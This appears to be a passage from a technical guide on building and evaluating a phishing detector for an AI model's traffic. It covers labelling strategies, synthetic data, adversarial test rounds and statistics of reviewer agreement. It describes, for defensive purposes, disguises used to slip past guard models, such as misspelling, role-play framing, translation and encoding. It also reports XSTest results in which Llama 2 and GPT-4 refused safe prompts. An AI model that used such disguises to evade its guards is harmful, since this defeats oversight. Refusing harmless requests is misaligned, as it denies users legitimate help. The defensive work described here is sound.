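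A language model given a written description of the category can also search for examples. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used one to find Reddit posts about harm from AI. They refined their prompt on 124 hand-labelled posts, ran it on a sample from all active forums, and kept the 1,000 forums with the highest share of hits. They refined the prompt again on 310 posts from those forums. When they noticed a recurring kind of false positive, such as general complaints about account access, they added an exclusion. The final prompt selected 575,000 of 5.7 million posts.

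To check the filter, they reviewed 50 selected posts and 50 rejected ones, and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. Those figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was a miss. But the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected, so if it missed posts at that rate throughout, recall over the whole collection is closer to 80%. One miss is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but a team still shouldn't calculate recall directly from a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected texts.

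Public datasets reduce the labelling needed, but their text often differs from what the classifier will see in use. Markov and colleagues trained a model on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on OpenAI's own traffic. Its AUPRC was 0.417 for hateful content and 0.063 for self-harm. The public texts tended to be short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's users sent much longer texts. After the team added synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled examples from the traffic, the scores rose to 0.843 and 0.621, and most of the improvement came with the traffic examples.

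The builders should also include conversations that an existing filter has blocked. Otherwise, the new detector will have no examples of the phishing that the filter already catches. Fraud investigators can write examples of scams that haven't yet appeared in the logs, though examples written on request tend to be tidier and more typical than those from real users.

### Using a model to choose what to label

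Once the builders have some labelled examples, they can train a rough model and use its scores to choose what reviewers label next. Researchers call this active learning. Markov and colleagues repeated the following steps:

1. They took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with their latest model.
2. They selected some texts at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores close to 0.5.
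3. They combined the selections, adjusted the mix to make it more varied, had reviewers label the texts, and trained the model again.

The random texts keep part of the collection representative of real traffic. The high-scoring texts include many positives, along with negatives that the model wrongly flags. Its predictions are least certain for texts scored near 0.5, so labelling those should improve the model the most.

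To test the procedure, the team started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 texts from the traffic and chose about 2,000 for labelling. They then repeated the test, choosing the texts at random.

| Label | Share of random selection | Share with active learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 times |
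| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 times |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 times |
| Any harm label | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 times |

More than half of the harmful texts in the 40% were sexual content. For self-harm, the three rounds would have produced about 110 examples, compared with about five from random sampling. If the phishing team achieved gains in the same range, it would need 1,100 to 2,500 labels instead of 25,000 to find 50 positives.

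These 2022 results don't show whether active learning finds every kind of positive. Silcock and Löwe tested this in 2026 on a set of social media comments, 1.34% of which were hate speech against religious groups. They first gave a small language model 50 positives, all about Muslims, and 50 negatives. They then added 100 new labels in each of ten rounds and measured how much hate against other religions the model could detect. They repeated each test 25 times.

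| How texts were chosen | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other religions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Scores closest to 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Least like the labelled texts | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

The method in the last row, discriminative active learning, trains a second model to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones. Reviewers then label the texts that this second model most confidently identifies as unlabelled. On average, this method found 101 new positives, 94 of them about religions missing from the starting set. The uncertainty method found 69, mostly about Muslims. The first model had confidently classified hate against other religions as harmless, so those comments never scored close to 0.5.

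Most of this would not show in F1 scores. Random selection and discriminative active learning had recall of 17% and 55% on the missing groups, yet neither had an F1 significantly below the best method's. The biased start can't be the only reason the uncertainty method did badly, because it found just 5% of positives even when the first 50 examples covered all the religions. In a second experiment, on news topics, nearly every method recovered the missing group. The problem seems to arise when the category is hard to recognise. Phishing probably is, because so much depends on who the sender claims to be.

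A phishing team that started with fake bank notices could therefore end up with a detector that misses fake supplier invoices. The team can reduce this risk by listing the types of phishing it knows about and searching for examples of each before the first round. OpenAI's mixture also gives some protection, because its random texts are chosen without using the model's scores. Silcock and Löwe tested each method on its own, so their results don't show how well such a mixture would work.

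The order of the methods also matters, because a weak model's uncertainty isn't very informative. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) describes a study of news comments in which people first labelled the 900 comments that the best model had most confidently given one of two rare labels. After this improved the model, the researchers moved on to comments it was unsure about. In *Gandalf the Red*, 100 to 200 labels per category were enough for the uncertainty method to start selecting real edge cases, such as prompts that mixed English with another language.

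*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a Google Ads method that needs no positive examples to start. A language model first labels a large number of adverts from a written description of, say, clickbait. A program then groups similar adverts and finds close neighbours that the model labelled differently, and experts label those pairs. A model with 3.25 billion parameters, trained on fewer than 500 expert labels, agreed with experts more than the same model trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. Cohen's kappa, the form of kappa for two reviewers, rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on one task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one.

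A smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, gained almost nothing. The comparison changed both who did the labelling and which adverts they labelled. The crowd's labels agreed with the experts' with a kappa of only 0.59 and 0.41 on the two tasks, so better labels could explain much of the gain. The result is still encouraging for a small team, which can produce a few hundred careful labels.

### Examples written by language models

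Language models can write examples when real traffic contains too few. In 2022, Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write posts about self-harm from a template filled with random details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text and a required word. The posts gave them enough material to train a first model and their reviewers.

Synthetic text also improved the model later. Early versions labelled "black women" as hateful. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. Only the sentences about people were hateful, so the model had to consider the subject and the insult together. Adding 69,000 curated examples to the public data raised the AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, but the score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093.

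The team also generated a much larger set, with twice as many examples as its labelled dataset. It checked this set less carefully, assuming that each text matched the label requested in its prompt. Adding these examples to the training data made the model worse. The team suspected that the noise hurt the model's performance because it already had plenty of good data.

Current models write far more convincingly than GPT-3, but the labels still need checking. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the game platform Roblox gave a language model its whole safety policy and had it write prompts for every category. Other models wrote replies, and further models labelled the results. The team compared those labelling models with GPT-4o, which found 90% of the harmful cases that human experts had identified but wrongly flagged 9%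 of the harmless ones. At that error rate, a phishing team that generated 1,000 harmless examples would have about 90 of them wrongly labelled as phishing.

Real posts are a better starting point than examples written from scratch, although rewriting them can change their meaning. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI systems respond to indirect expressions of distress. The researchers took real posts, many from Singapore, and had language models rewrite most of them as chat messages, search queries or answers to an intake form. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the rewrites and found that about 10% had not preserved the severity of the original, so a label copied from the original post could be wrong for any of those. By contrast, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found no significant difference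 between how assistants handled 184 harmful posts and how they handled the rewrites, but a classifier might still pick up differences in style.

There is some evidence that it would. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that language models used as moderators did well on synthetic benchmarks and poorly on real posts, and suggests that they had adapted to the predictable grammar of generated text. Differences in how the datasets define hate speech may also explain part of the gap. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) is about software, but its comparison is closer to OpenAI's. Detectors trained only on synthetic samples did much worse on real malware, and those trained on a mixture did slightly worse than those trained on real samples alone. The real samples were already enough for near-perfect scores, so the synthetic ones could add little.

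*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the most elaborate attempt to deal with the difference in style. Astroware AI generated the guard's training examples from a written list of policies. The generator wrote a harmful request and a harmless one together, both imitating the length, tone and vocabulary of the same real prompt, so that style couldn't reveal the label. The smaller version of the guard averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven public test sets. But some of the imitated prompts came from the training portions of four of those datasets, so the score may be higher than an operator would see on its own traffic.

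For phishing, it makes sense to use synthetic text to fill known gaps. If the traffic contains only three fake delivery notices, the builders can generate variations on them and have reviewers label the results. The synthetic conversations don't need to include a finished phishing message, because under the guidance a request is positive even if the assistant refuses. Examples in which the assistant did help should come from the logs, which already contain them.

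### Hard negatives and matched pairs

A detector trained on phishing and random chat could learn that any mention of a bank password means phishing. Hard negatives prevent this, but ordinary negatives are needed too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used both kinds to train a filter that removed texts related to biological threats from a language model's training data. The positives were expert-labelled documents. The negatives included general text on other subjects and general biology texts, which share much of the positives' vocabulary. Without the biology texts, the filter could have learned to remove everything about biology.

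*HaloGuard 1.0* makes the same distinction between hard negatives, meant to prevent false flags on topics close to a harm, and ordinary negatives, meant to prevent them on everyday requests. Harmless examples make up 65% of the dataset, and almost three-quarters of those are hard negatives.

The wording of the examples also needs to be balanced, so that a harmless phrase doesn't appear mostly under one label. Markov and colleagues found that their model could label the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful even with no other text. Of the 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 were hateful, so the phrase predicted the label well. The team looked for similar cases by deleting words from each training text for as long as the model's score stayed above 0.8. On average, this reduced a text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The team reviewed the rest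 by hand, labelled them and added them to the training data.

Matched pairs, like the example pair in the guidance, address the problem directly because the two examples differ only in the detail that decides the label. Each of the three elements in the phishing definition can have its own pairs.

| Element | Positive | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a message or page | A user asks for a copy of a bank's login page to put online. | A user asks how customers can recognise a copy of a bank's login page. |
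| False claim to be a trusted sender | A user wants to tell another firm's customers, in that firm's name, to pay into a new account. | A user wants to tell her own firm's customers to pay into its new account. |
| Passwords or money | A user wants a fake notice from head office that asks staff for their passwords. | A user wants a fake notice from head office that announces a national biscuit day. |

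If reviewers give both examples in a pair the same label, either the guidance is unclear or the pair doesn't isolate the detail. The second pair could cause trouble in practice, because a criminal can claim to own the firm. The builders should write such pairs so that the conversation contains enough information to decide the label, and use the guidance to cover claims that reviewers can't verify.

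Paired examples can introduce a misleading pattern. If every harmless version mentions a lesson or a newspaper article, a model may learn that any request mentioning a lesson is safe, which an attacker could exploit. The builders therefore also need positive examples with the same framing, such as a request for a ready-to-send message that is presented as part of a lesson.

### Test suites and adversarial rounds

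The 21 "all immigrants" examples came from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors. Its developers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They then wrote 29 tests, each for one ability, such as recognising a slur or a quotation that condemns hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. Five people checked each text, and the developers removed unclear ones, leaving 3,728.

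The tests revealed failures that an overall score would have hidden. Jigsaw's Perspective caught every direct threat, but it correctly classified only 4% of non-hateful sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". It also wrongly flagged 84% of texts that quoted hate to condemn it. Another commercial detector, SiftNinja, got 96% of the "deserves to die" sentences right, but mainly because it flagged so little, and it missed more than 95% of the direct threats. Results on hateful and non-hateful examples therefore need to be read together.

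*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to AI assistants. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. Single words triggered many of these refusals, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

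Both suites remain in use. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the hate speech tests to ten languages, with up to 27 tests in each. Developers of guard models now use XSTest to measure false flags, but it no longer separates good guards very well. One guard, in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flags 4.8% of the safe prompts. Its successor, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), flags 4.0%, a difference of only two prompts out of 250. HaloGuard's training data also draws on XSTest, so XSTest is not an independent test of HaloGuard.

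Fixed test suites cover only the weaknesses their writers thought of. In an adversarial round, people try to fool the current detector, reviewers label their attempts, and the builders add the successful ones to the training data before the next round. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, made such rounds easier to run. Markov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on such data made models harder to fool. Their own staff found that a "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

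The results of adversarial testing depend on who takes part and which detector they attack. Security engineers may never try the approach a fraudster would use, and this year's model may correctly classify texts that last year's got wrong. Astroware AI now runs these tests continuously, which keeps the examples current. For a small team, an afternoon of testing with five colleagues before each release would be a reasonable start.

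### Covering the common disguises

An adversarial example can hide its meaning in several ways, and a test set should have some of each.

| Disguise | What changes | Why it causes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Letters, spacing or encoding | In 2020, Perspective caught only 74% of hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, as Röttger and colleagues found. |
| Paraphrase | The wording, but not the meaning | In the same tests, Perspective caught 99% of openly dehumanising statements and 85% of implied insults. |
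| Euphemism | A code word replaces the obvious one | Experts told Tan and colleagues that young people in Singapore say "barcode" for self-harm scars. |
| Harmless framing | A story, job or lesson surrounds the request | The framing is common in honest requests too. |
| Another language | The language or script | An early test of HaloGuard missed many more harmful prompts in translation than in English. |

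Modern language models probably handle misspellings better than Perspective did in 2020. Euphemisms are harder to collect, because a search for known terms misses unknown ones. Tan and colleagues kept uncertain posts that had no obvious self-harm keyword. They also held three rounds of discussion with ten mental health specialists, who supplied current expressions. People who deal with fraud complaints could do the same for phishing.

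Any disguise used on harmful texts, such as translation, role-play or encoding, should appear on harmless texts as well. Astroware's developers first translated only the harmful prompts, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers corrected this by translating both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair into 46 languages, and they applied the same role-play frames and encodings to both.

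### Duplicates, privacy and the test set

One person may send the assistant 60 nearly identical requests for the same fake notice. If reviewers label all 60, they learn little after the first, and the detector may become very good at detecting that one scam. A program can group similar texts so that reviewers see only one from each group. Fuxman, Chia and colleagues did this with adverts in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024). But the random sample should keep its duplicates, because they are part of the traffic the detector will face.

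Conversations about phishing are full of names, account numbers and email addresses, and those people never agreed to have reviewers read them. OpenAI's team masked such details before anyone labelled the texts. Tan and colleagues replaced names automatically and then searched for anything the program had missed. Searching online for a post's exact wording can also reveal its author, so Rowe and colleagues plan to release only summaries of the Reddit posts.

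Masking needs care in this category because the name of the supposed sender often determines the label. If a program deletes every company name, reviewers can't tell whether a user is writing for her own firm or posing as another. The program should instead replace each name with an invented one and use the same replacement throughout the conversation. It should mask positives and negatives in the same way, or the invented names will reveal the label.

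Finally, the builders have to decide which examples to use for development and which to keep for testing. If they split the texts at random, versions of the same conversation can end up in both the training and test sets, and a detector could then score well by memorizing conversations. Suppose they have 50 conversations, each in ten versions with different wordings or disguises, and they randomly put 20% of the 500 texts in the test set. The chance that all nine other versions of a given test text are also in the test set is 0.2 to the power of nine, or about one in two million. Even with only two versions of each conversation, 80% of the test texts would have their other version in the training set.

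*HaloGuard 1.0* avoids this by assigning whole families of texts to one side. A family includes the original prompt, its harmless twin, and all their disguises and translations. The phishing team should also treat the 60 requests for the same fake notice, and any synthetic examples based on them, as one family. It therefore has to record each new text's source conversation when it creates the text, because a translated or heavily reworded copy is difficult to match with its original later.

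## How do you measure whether reviewers agree?

The builders can test the guidance by asking several reviewers to label the same conversations. If two reviewers read the same guidance and still give different labels, a conversation's label depends on who reviews it. Discovering this after labelling 400 conversations wastes much less work than discovering it after 20,000.

Measuring agreement is fairly simple when about half of the texts are positive. It is harder for a rare category like phishing, because reviewers can agree on nearly all the texts and still disagree about most of the positives.

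### Designing the study

Random traffic contains too little phishing for an agreement study, so the builders need an enriched sample, with a much higher share of likely positives and borderline cases. A sample of 400 might have the following mix.

| Part of the sample | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Likely positives, found by search or by an early model | 150 | Whether reviewers recognise phishing |
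| Borderline cases and hard negatives | 150 | Whether they draw the line in the same place |
| Random traffic | 100 | Whether they wrongly mark ordinary conversations |

The builders should shuffle the conversations and hide where each one came from. The 100 random conversations are only a rough check. Even if the reviewers mark none of them as phishing, they could still be wrongly marking up to about 3% of ordinary conversations, or 3,000 a day on the assistant's traffic.

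Reviewers should work alone, use the same version of the guidance, and finish before anyone discusses a case. In Rowe and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, two people labelled each sample separately and settled their differences only afterwards. The agreement figures come from the labels before the discussion. The conversations should also be new to the reviewers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X about OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model. Two researchers read all the posts, worked out codes together, and then each applied them to the same posts. Their agreement shows how well the people who devised a scheme can apply it, but a newcomer who had only the written codes might do worse.

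Labelling rare harms is monotonous, so some researchers plant a few known positives to check that reviewers are paying attention. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* hid four known positives in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and anyone who missed one had to label the whole batch again. The phishing team could do the same, but it should leave the planted conversations out of the agreement figures if it chose them because they were obvious.

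Measuring agreement takes at least two reviewers, and a third can show which one disagrees with the others. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an invented example of five obstetricians who judge 20 recordings of babies' heart rates. Pairs of the first four doctors agree on 88% of the recordings on average. Including the fifth lowers the average to 73%, because that doctor calls 12 recordings abnormal while the others call 6 to 9 abnormal. If only the fifth doctor and one of the others had judged the recordings, nobody could have told which of the two was unusual.

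The number of conversations you need depends on how precise the result has to be. Vanbelle and colleagues calculated how many cases it takes to estimate agreement of about 80% with a 95% confidence interval ten points wide, if 35% of the cases are abnormal. Three observers need 144 cases and eight need 95. Agreement about the positives takes a larger sample, because conversations that everyone marks negative don't count towards it. If two reviewers have a positive agreement of about 80% (the next part gives the formula), the usual large-sample approximation shows that estimating it within 10 points takes about 45 conversations that at least one reviewer marks positive. Estimating it within 5 points takes about 180. The sample of 400 should contain close to 180 such conversations. Labelling all 400 at a minute each would take each reviewer just under seven hours.

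The phishing guidance also lets reviewers answer "unclear" or "missing context". The builders should keep those answers when calculating agreement, because dropping them removes the hardest cases and makes the guidance look better than it is. They should report how often reviewers used each answer, and if one reviewer answers "unclear" and another answers "positive" or "negative", they should count that as a disagreement. They should also calculate agreement separately for "Request" and "Reply", since reviewers may find one much easier than the other.

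### The coefficients

For two reviewers, every measure of agreement is calculated from four counts. Let a be the number of texts that both mark positive, b the number that only the first marks positive, c the number that only the second marks positive, and d the number that both mark negative. The total number of texts is n.

percent agreement = (a + d) / n

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

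negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Percent agreement is the share of texts that the reviewers label the same way. Positive agreement estimates how likely a second reviewer is to confirm a positive label. It has the same formula as F1, with one reviewer's labels used as the detector's output and the other's as the reference labels. Negative agreement is the same measure for negative labels.

The other coefficients discount the agreement expected by chance, and they all have the same form:

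coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The coefficients differ in how they calculate the expected level. In the table below, p1 and p2 are the shares of texts that each reviewer marks positive, p is the share of positives among all labels, and M is the number of labels.

| Coefficient | Reviewers | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) |
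| Scott's pi | Two | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | 1 − 2p(1 − p) × M / (M − 1) |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | 2p(1 − p) |

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers' agreement with the agreement expected if each labelled texts at random, keeping their own share of positives. Scott's pi uses the average share for both reviewers. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to larger groups by averaging the observed agreement over every pair of reviewers. If three reviewers split two to one, for example, one of the three pairs agrees, so the observed agreement for that text is one third. To extend positive agreement to groups, the builders add up the numerator and the denominator over all the pairs before dividing.

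Krippendorff's alpha also uses the pooled share, with a small correction for sample size. The formula in the table is for two labels and complete data. With two reviewers, alpha is therefore very close to Scott's pi. Some guides equate it with Cohen's kappa instead, including *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language data. Alpha and kappa can differ noticeably when one reviewer is stricter. Suppose a lenient reviewer marks 60 of 100 conversations positive, and a strict one marks only 20 of those 60 and no others. Cohen's kappa is 0.29, while alpha and Scott's pi are both 0.17. The gap is smaller in Lai's data, where one researcher gave 1.8% of posts a code for using the chatbot in place of human company and the other gave it to 7.7%. Kappa was 0.31 and alpha was 0.29.

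AC1 calculates the agreement expected by chance differently. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that reviewers guess only when they are unsure, so expected agreement should never exceed 0.5. When half the labels are positive, expected agreement is 0.5 for both AC1 and Fleiss' kappa, so the two scores are equal. When positives are rare, expected agreement is close to 1 for kappa and close to 0 for AC1.

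### The same two reviewers at different prevalences

Suppose two reviewers label 10,000 texts, of which 1% are phishing. Each reviewer catches 90% of the phishing texts and correctly clears 99% of the rest. Their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake on a text doesn't make the other's more likely.

Of the 100 positives, both reviewers catch 81, they split on 18, and both miss 1. Of the 9,900 negatives, both wrongly mark 1, they split on 196, and both clear 9,703. In total, both say yes to 82 texts, they split on 214, and both say no to 9,704. Each reviewer marks 189 texts positive, or 1.89%. The measures follow from these counts:

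- Percent agreement is (82 + 9,704) / 10,000, or 97.9%.
- Positive agreement is 2 × 82 / (189 + 189), or 43%.
- For Cohen's kappa, expected agreement is 0.0189² + 0.9811², or 0.963. Kappa is therefore (0.9786 − 0.9629) / (1 − 0.9629), or 0.42.
- For AC1, expected agreement is 2 × 0.0189 × 0.9811, or 0.037. AC1 is therefore (0.9786 − 0.0371) / (1 − 0.0371), or 0.98.

The same calculation for two other samples gives the following results. The last column has the prevalence of the assistant's own traffic.

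| Per 10,000 texts | 50% positive | 1% positive | 0.2% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 4,050 | 82 | 17 |
| They split | 999 | 214 | 201 |
| Both say no | 4,951 | 9,704 | 9,782 |
| Percent agreement | 90.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Positive agreement | 89% | 43% | 15% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in all three columns. As positives become rarer, percent agreement and AC1 rise, while kappa and positive agreement fall.

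The fall in kappa reflects a real change in the labels, though statisticians often call it a paradox. At 1% prevalence, 99 of the 189 texts that each reviewer marks positive are harmless. If the builders scored a perfect detector against one reviewer's labels, it would appear to find only 90 of the 189 positives, a recall of 48%. At 50% prevalence, the same detector would have a measured recall of 99%. So a low kappa on rare positives is a good reason to doubt the labels, but it isn't evidence that the reviewers are careless or that the guidance is bad.

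Kappa and positive agreement fall together for a reason. When both reviewers mark the same share p of texts positive, the two measures are linked:

positive agreement = kappa + p × (1 − kappa)

For a rare category, kappa is roughly the chance that a second reviewer would agree on an item that the first reviewer marked positive.

The assumption that reviewers make errors independently is probably false. Reviewers tend to mislabel the same difficult texts, and shared errors count as agreement. Real reviewers with these accuracy rates would therefore agree more often than the table shows, and a kappa of 0.80 could come from reviewers who are less accurate than these two.

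### Should AC1 replace kappa?

Several studies recommend AC1 for rare labels. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports that critics of kappa object that it gives two experts no credit for marking nearly everything negative, though they may do so because nearly everything is negative. The critics also consider it unrealistic to suppose that reviewers guess on every text. Both objections are reasonable, since the phishing reviewers do read the conversations and most of the 9,704 joint negatives are correct.

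AC1 barely changes even when the reviewers no longer agree about positives. In every column of the table below, each reviewer marks 189 of 10,000 texts positive. The first column repeats the results for the careful reviewers. In the second, the reviewers choose their 189 texts at random. In the third, they never choose the same text.

| Per 10,000 texts | Careful | Random | No positives in common |
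|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 82 | 4 | 0 |
| They split | 214 | 371 | 378 |
| Percent agreement | 97.9% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Positive agreement | 43% | 2% | 0% |

With these shares of positives, AC1 can't fall below 0.96 however the reviewers label. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note more generally in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 can be positive even when people label independently at random. They treat this as a property of AC1's model of chance and don't think either coefficient gives the one correct amount of agreement.

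Prevalence also affects AC1. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four language models that read company filings. Changing which documents counted moved the prevalence closer to one half. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.822 to 0.834, while AC1 fell from 0.912 to 0.906. The changes are small but in opposite directions, which the paper attributes to the two measures' different formulas for chance agreement.

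#### A study of clinical trials

The best-known advice to use AC1 comes from Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, their agreement was 0.84, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues considered the kappa plainly wrong and concluded that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

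But the evaluators marked 4, 0 and 6 trials as community trials. All three agreed on 48 of the 57 trials, which gives the 0.84. The ten "community" marks must therefore fall on the nine disputed trials, so only one trial can have received two of them. Positive agreement on community trials was therefore about 10%. These labels would be good enough for a review that only needed to know that most trials randomise individuals, but nearly useless for one that had to find the community trials. You couldn't tell this from the 0.84 or the 0.88.

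On another question, about the type of trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one. A safety team would want to know about this kind of failure, but could miss it by looking only at AC1, because 0.78 suggests good agreement.

The same pattern appears in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-wrote. In the study, pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For three disorders, one pair agreed that nine of ten patients didn't have the disorder and disagreed about the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The researchers take this as support for AC1, but the pair never agreed that a patient had one of these disorders. One disputed patient is too little evidence to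 call the clinicians either reliable or unreliable.

#### Posts about GPT-4o

Lai also chose AC1 as the main measure. Averaged over ten codes, the two researchers agreed on 94.9% of posts, with an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of about 0.51. Lai published every measure for every code, so readers can check individual codes as well as the average.

| Code | Percent agreement | AC1 | Cohen's kappa | Positive agreement |
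|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the chatbot as more than a tool | 91.8% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Feels valued or understood by it | 91.4% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 39% |
| Uses it in place of human company | 93.6% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 33% |
| Relies on it too much for decisions | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The first two codes have almost the same percent agreement. AC1 is higher for the second, but on the first, when one researcher marked a post, the other was more than twice as likely to have marked it too. Anyone who used AC1 to decide which code needed clearer instructions would have picked the first, when the second needed them more. On the last code, one researcher marked a single post and the other marked none. Lai attributes the zero kappa on such codes to their rarity. One marked post is too little evidence to show that the code is unreliable or to support an AC1 of 1.00.

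#### Scam labels

The moderation study is the most relevant to phishing because its definition of a scam included phishing attempts. Three native speakers labelled each tweet. Their average kappa for scams was 0.25 and their raw agreement was above 97%, which together imply that they marked no more than about 2% of tweets as scams. By the formula that links kappa and positive agreement, a second reviewer would have confirmed a scam label only about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from eight languages.

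Kappa for scams ranged from 0.13 in Indonesian to 0.39 in Arabic. It reached 0.62 in a separate sample of English tweets from India, so kappa for scams isn't always low, although scams may also have been more common in that sample. If the moderation team had reported only AC1, which would have been well above 0.9, readers could easily have missed the low kappa values.

A dataset can still be usable when kappa is low. *BanTMedQA* (2026) describes a Bangla medical dataset that two people checked. Each approved 95% of the items, and they agreed on 90.4%, which gave a kappa of −0.01 and an AC1 of 0.89. These figures imply that they agreed on only about 4% of rejections. The developers reported both coefficients and declined to claim high agreement beyond chance. They also kept an item only if both people approved it, so every disputed item was left out. This approach suits a team building a phishing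 classifier less well, because dropping every disputed conversation would remove the borderline cases from its test set.

AC1 should therefore not replace kappa when the harm is rare. A report can include AC1 alongside kappa to show that reviewers agree on most texts, as long as it also includes positive agreement.

### Confidence intervals by resampling

An agreement figure from 400 conversations would have been slightly different with a different 400. The builders can estimate how much it would vary by resampling the conversations, a method called the bootstrap. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes the following steps.

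1. Draw 400 conversations at random from the 400 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the reviewers' labels for each conversation together.
2. Calculate the coefficient on this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times and sort the results.
4. Take roughly the 25th and the 975th values as the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

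Zapf and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in 81 situations. With 200 texts, the 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. They were less dependable with fewer texts, and with three reviewers rather than five or ten.

Statistical software often calculates confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa with a formula designed to test whether the true value is zero. Zapf and colleagues found that these intervals missed the true value too often, even with 1,000 texts. They also tested Krippendorff's own resampling procedure for alpha. In simulations with 100 texts, the median rate at which its intervals contained the true value was only about 60%. One likely reason is that the procedure doesn't keep each text's labels together.

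In an enriched sample, the builders fixed the numbers of likely positives, borderline cases and random conversations, so they should resample within each part and keep those numbers the same. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which measures agreement between two language models that labelled research papers, does this with 2,000 resamples. If the sample includes several versions of one conversation, the builders should draw them as a unit, because ten rewordings of a fake bank notice aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

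A confidence interval computed by resampling conversations doesn't account for which reviewers were chosen. If the study used the three most experienced people on the team, you can't use the interval to estimate how well new recruits would agree.

Alpha is a better choice than Fleiss' kappa when reviewers label overlapping but different batches, because it handles missing labels better. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the labels at random, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value. Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%, because it can use only texts with a full set of labels. Alpha doesn't correct for reviewers skipping the hard conversations, since those labels aren't missing at random.

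### Why no value is a pass mark

The most popular scale for describing kappa in words comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. It calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800.

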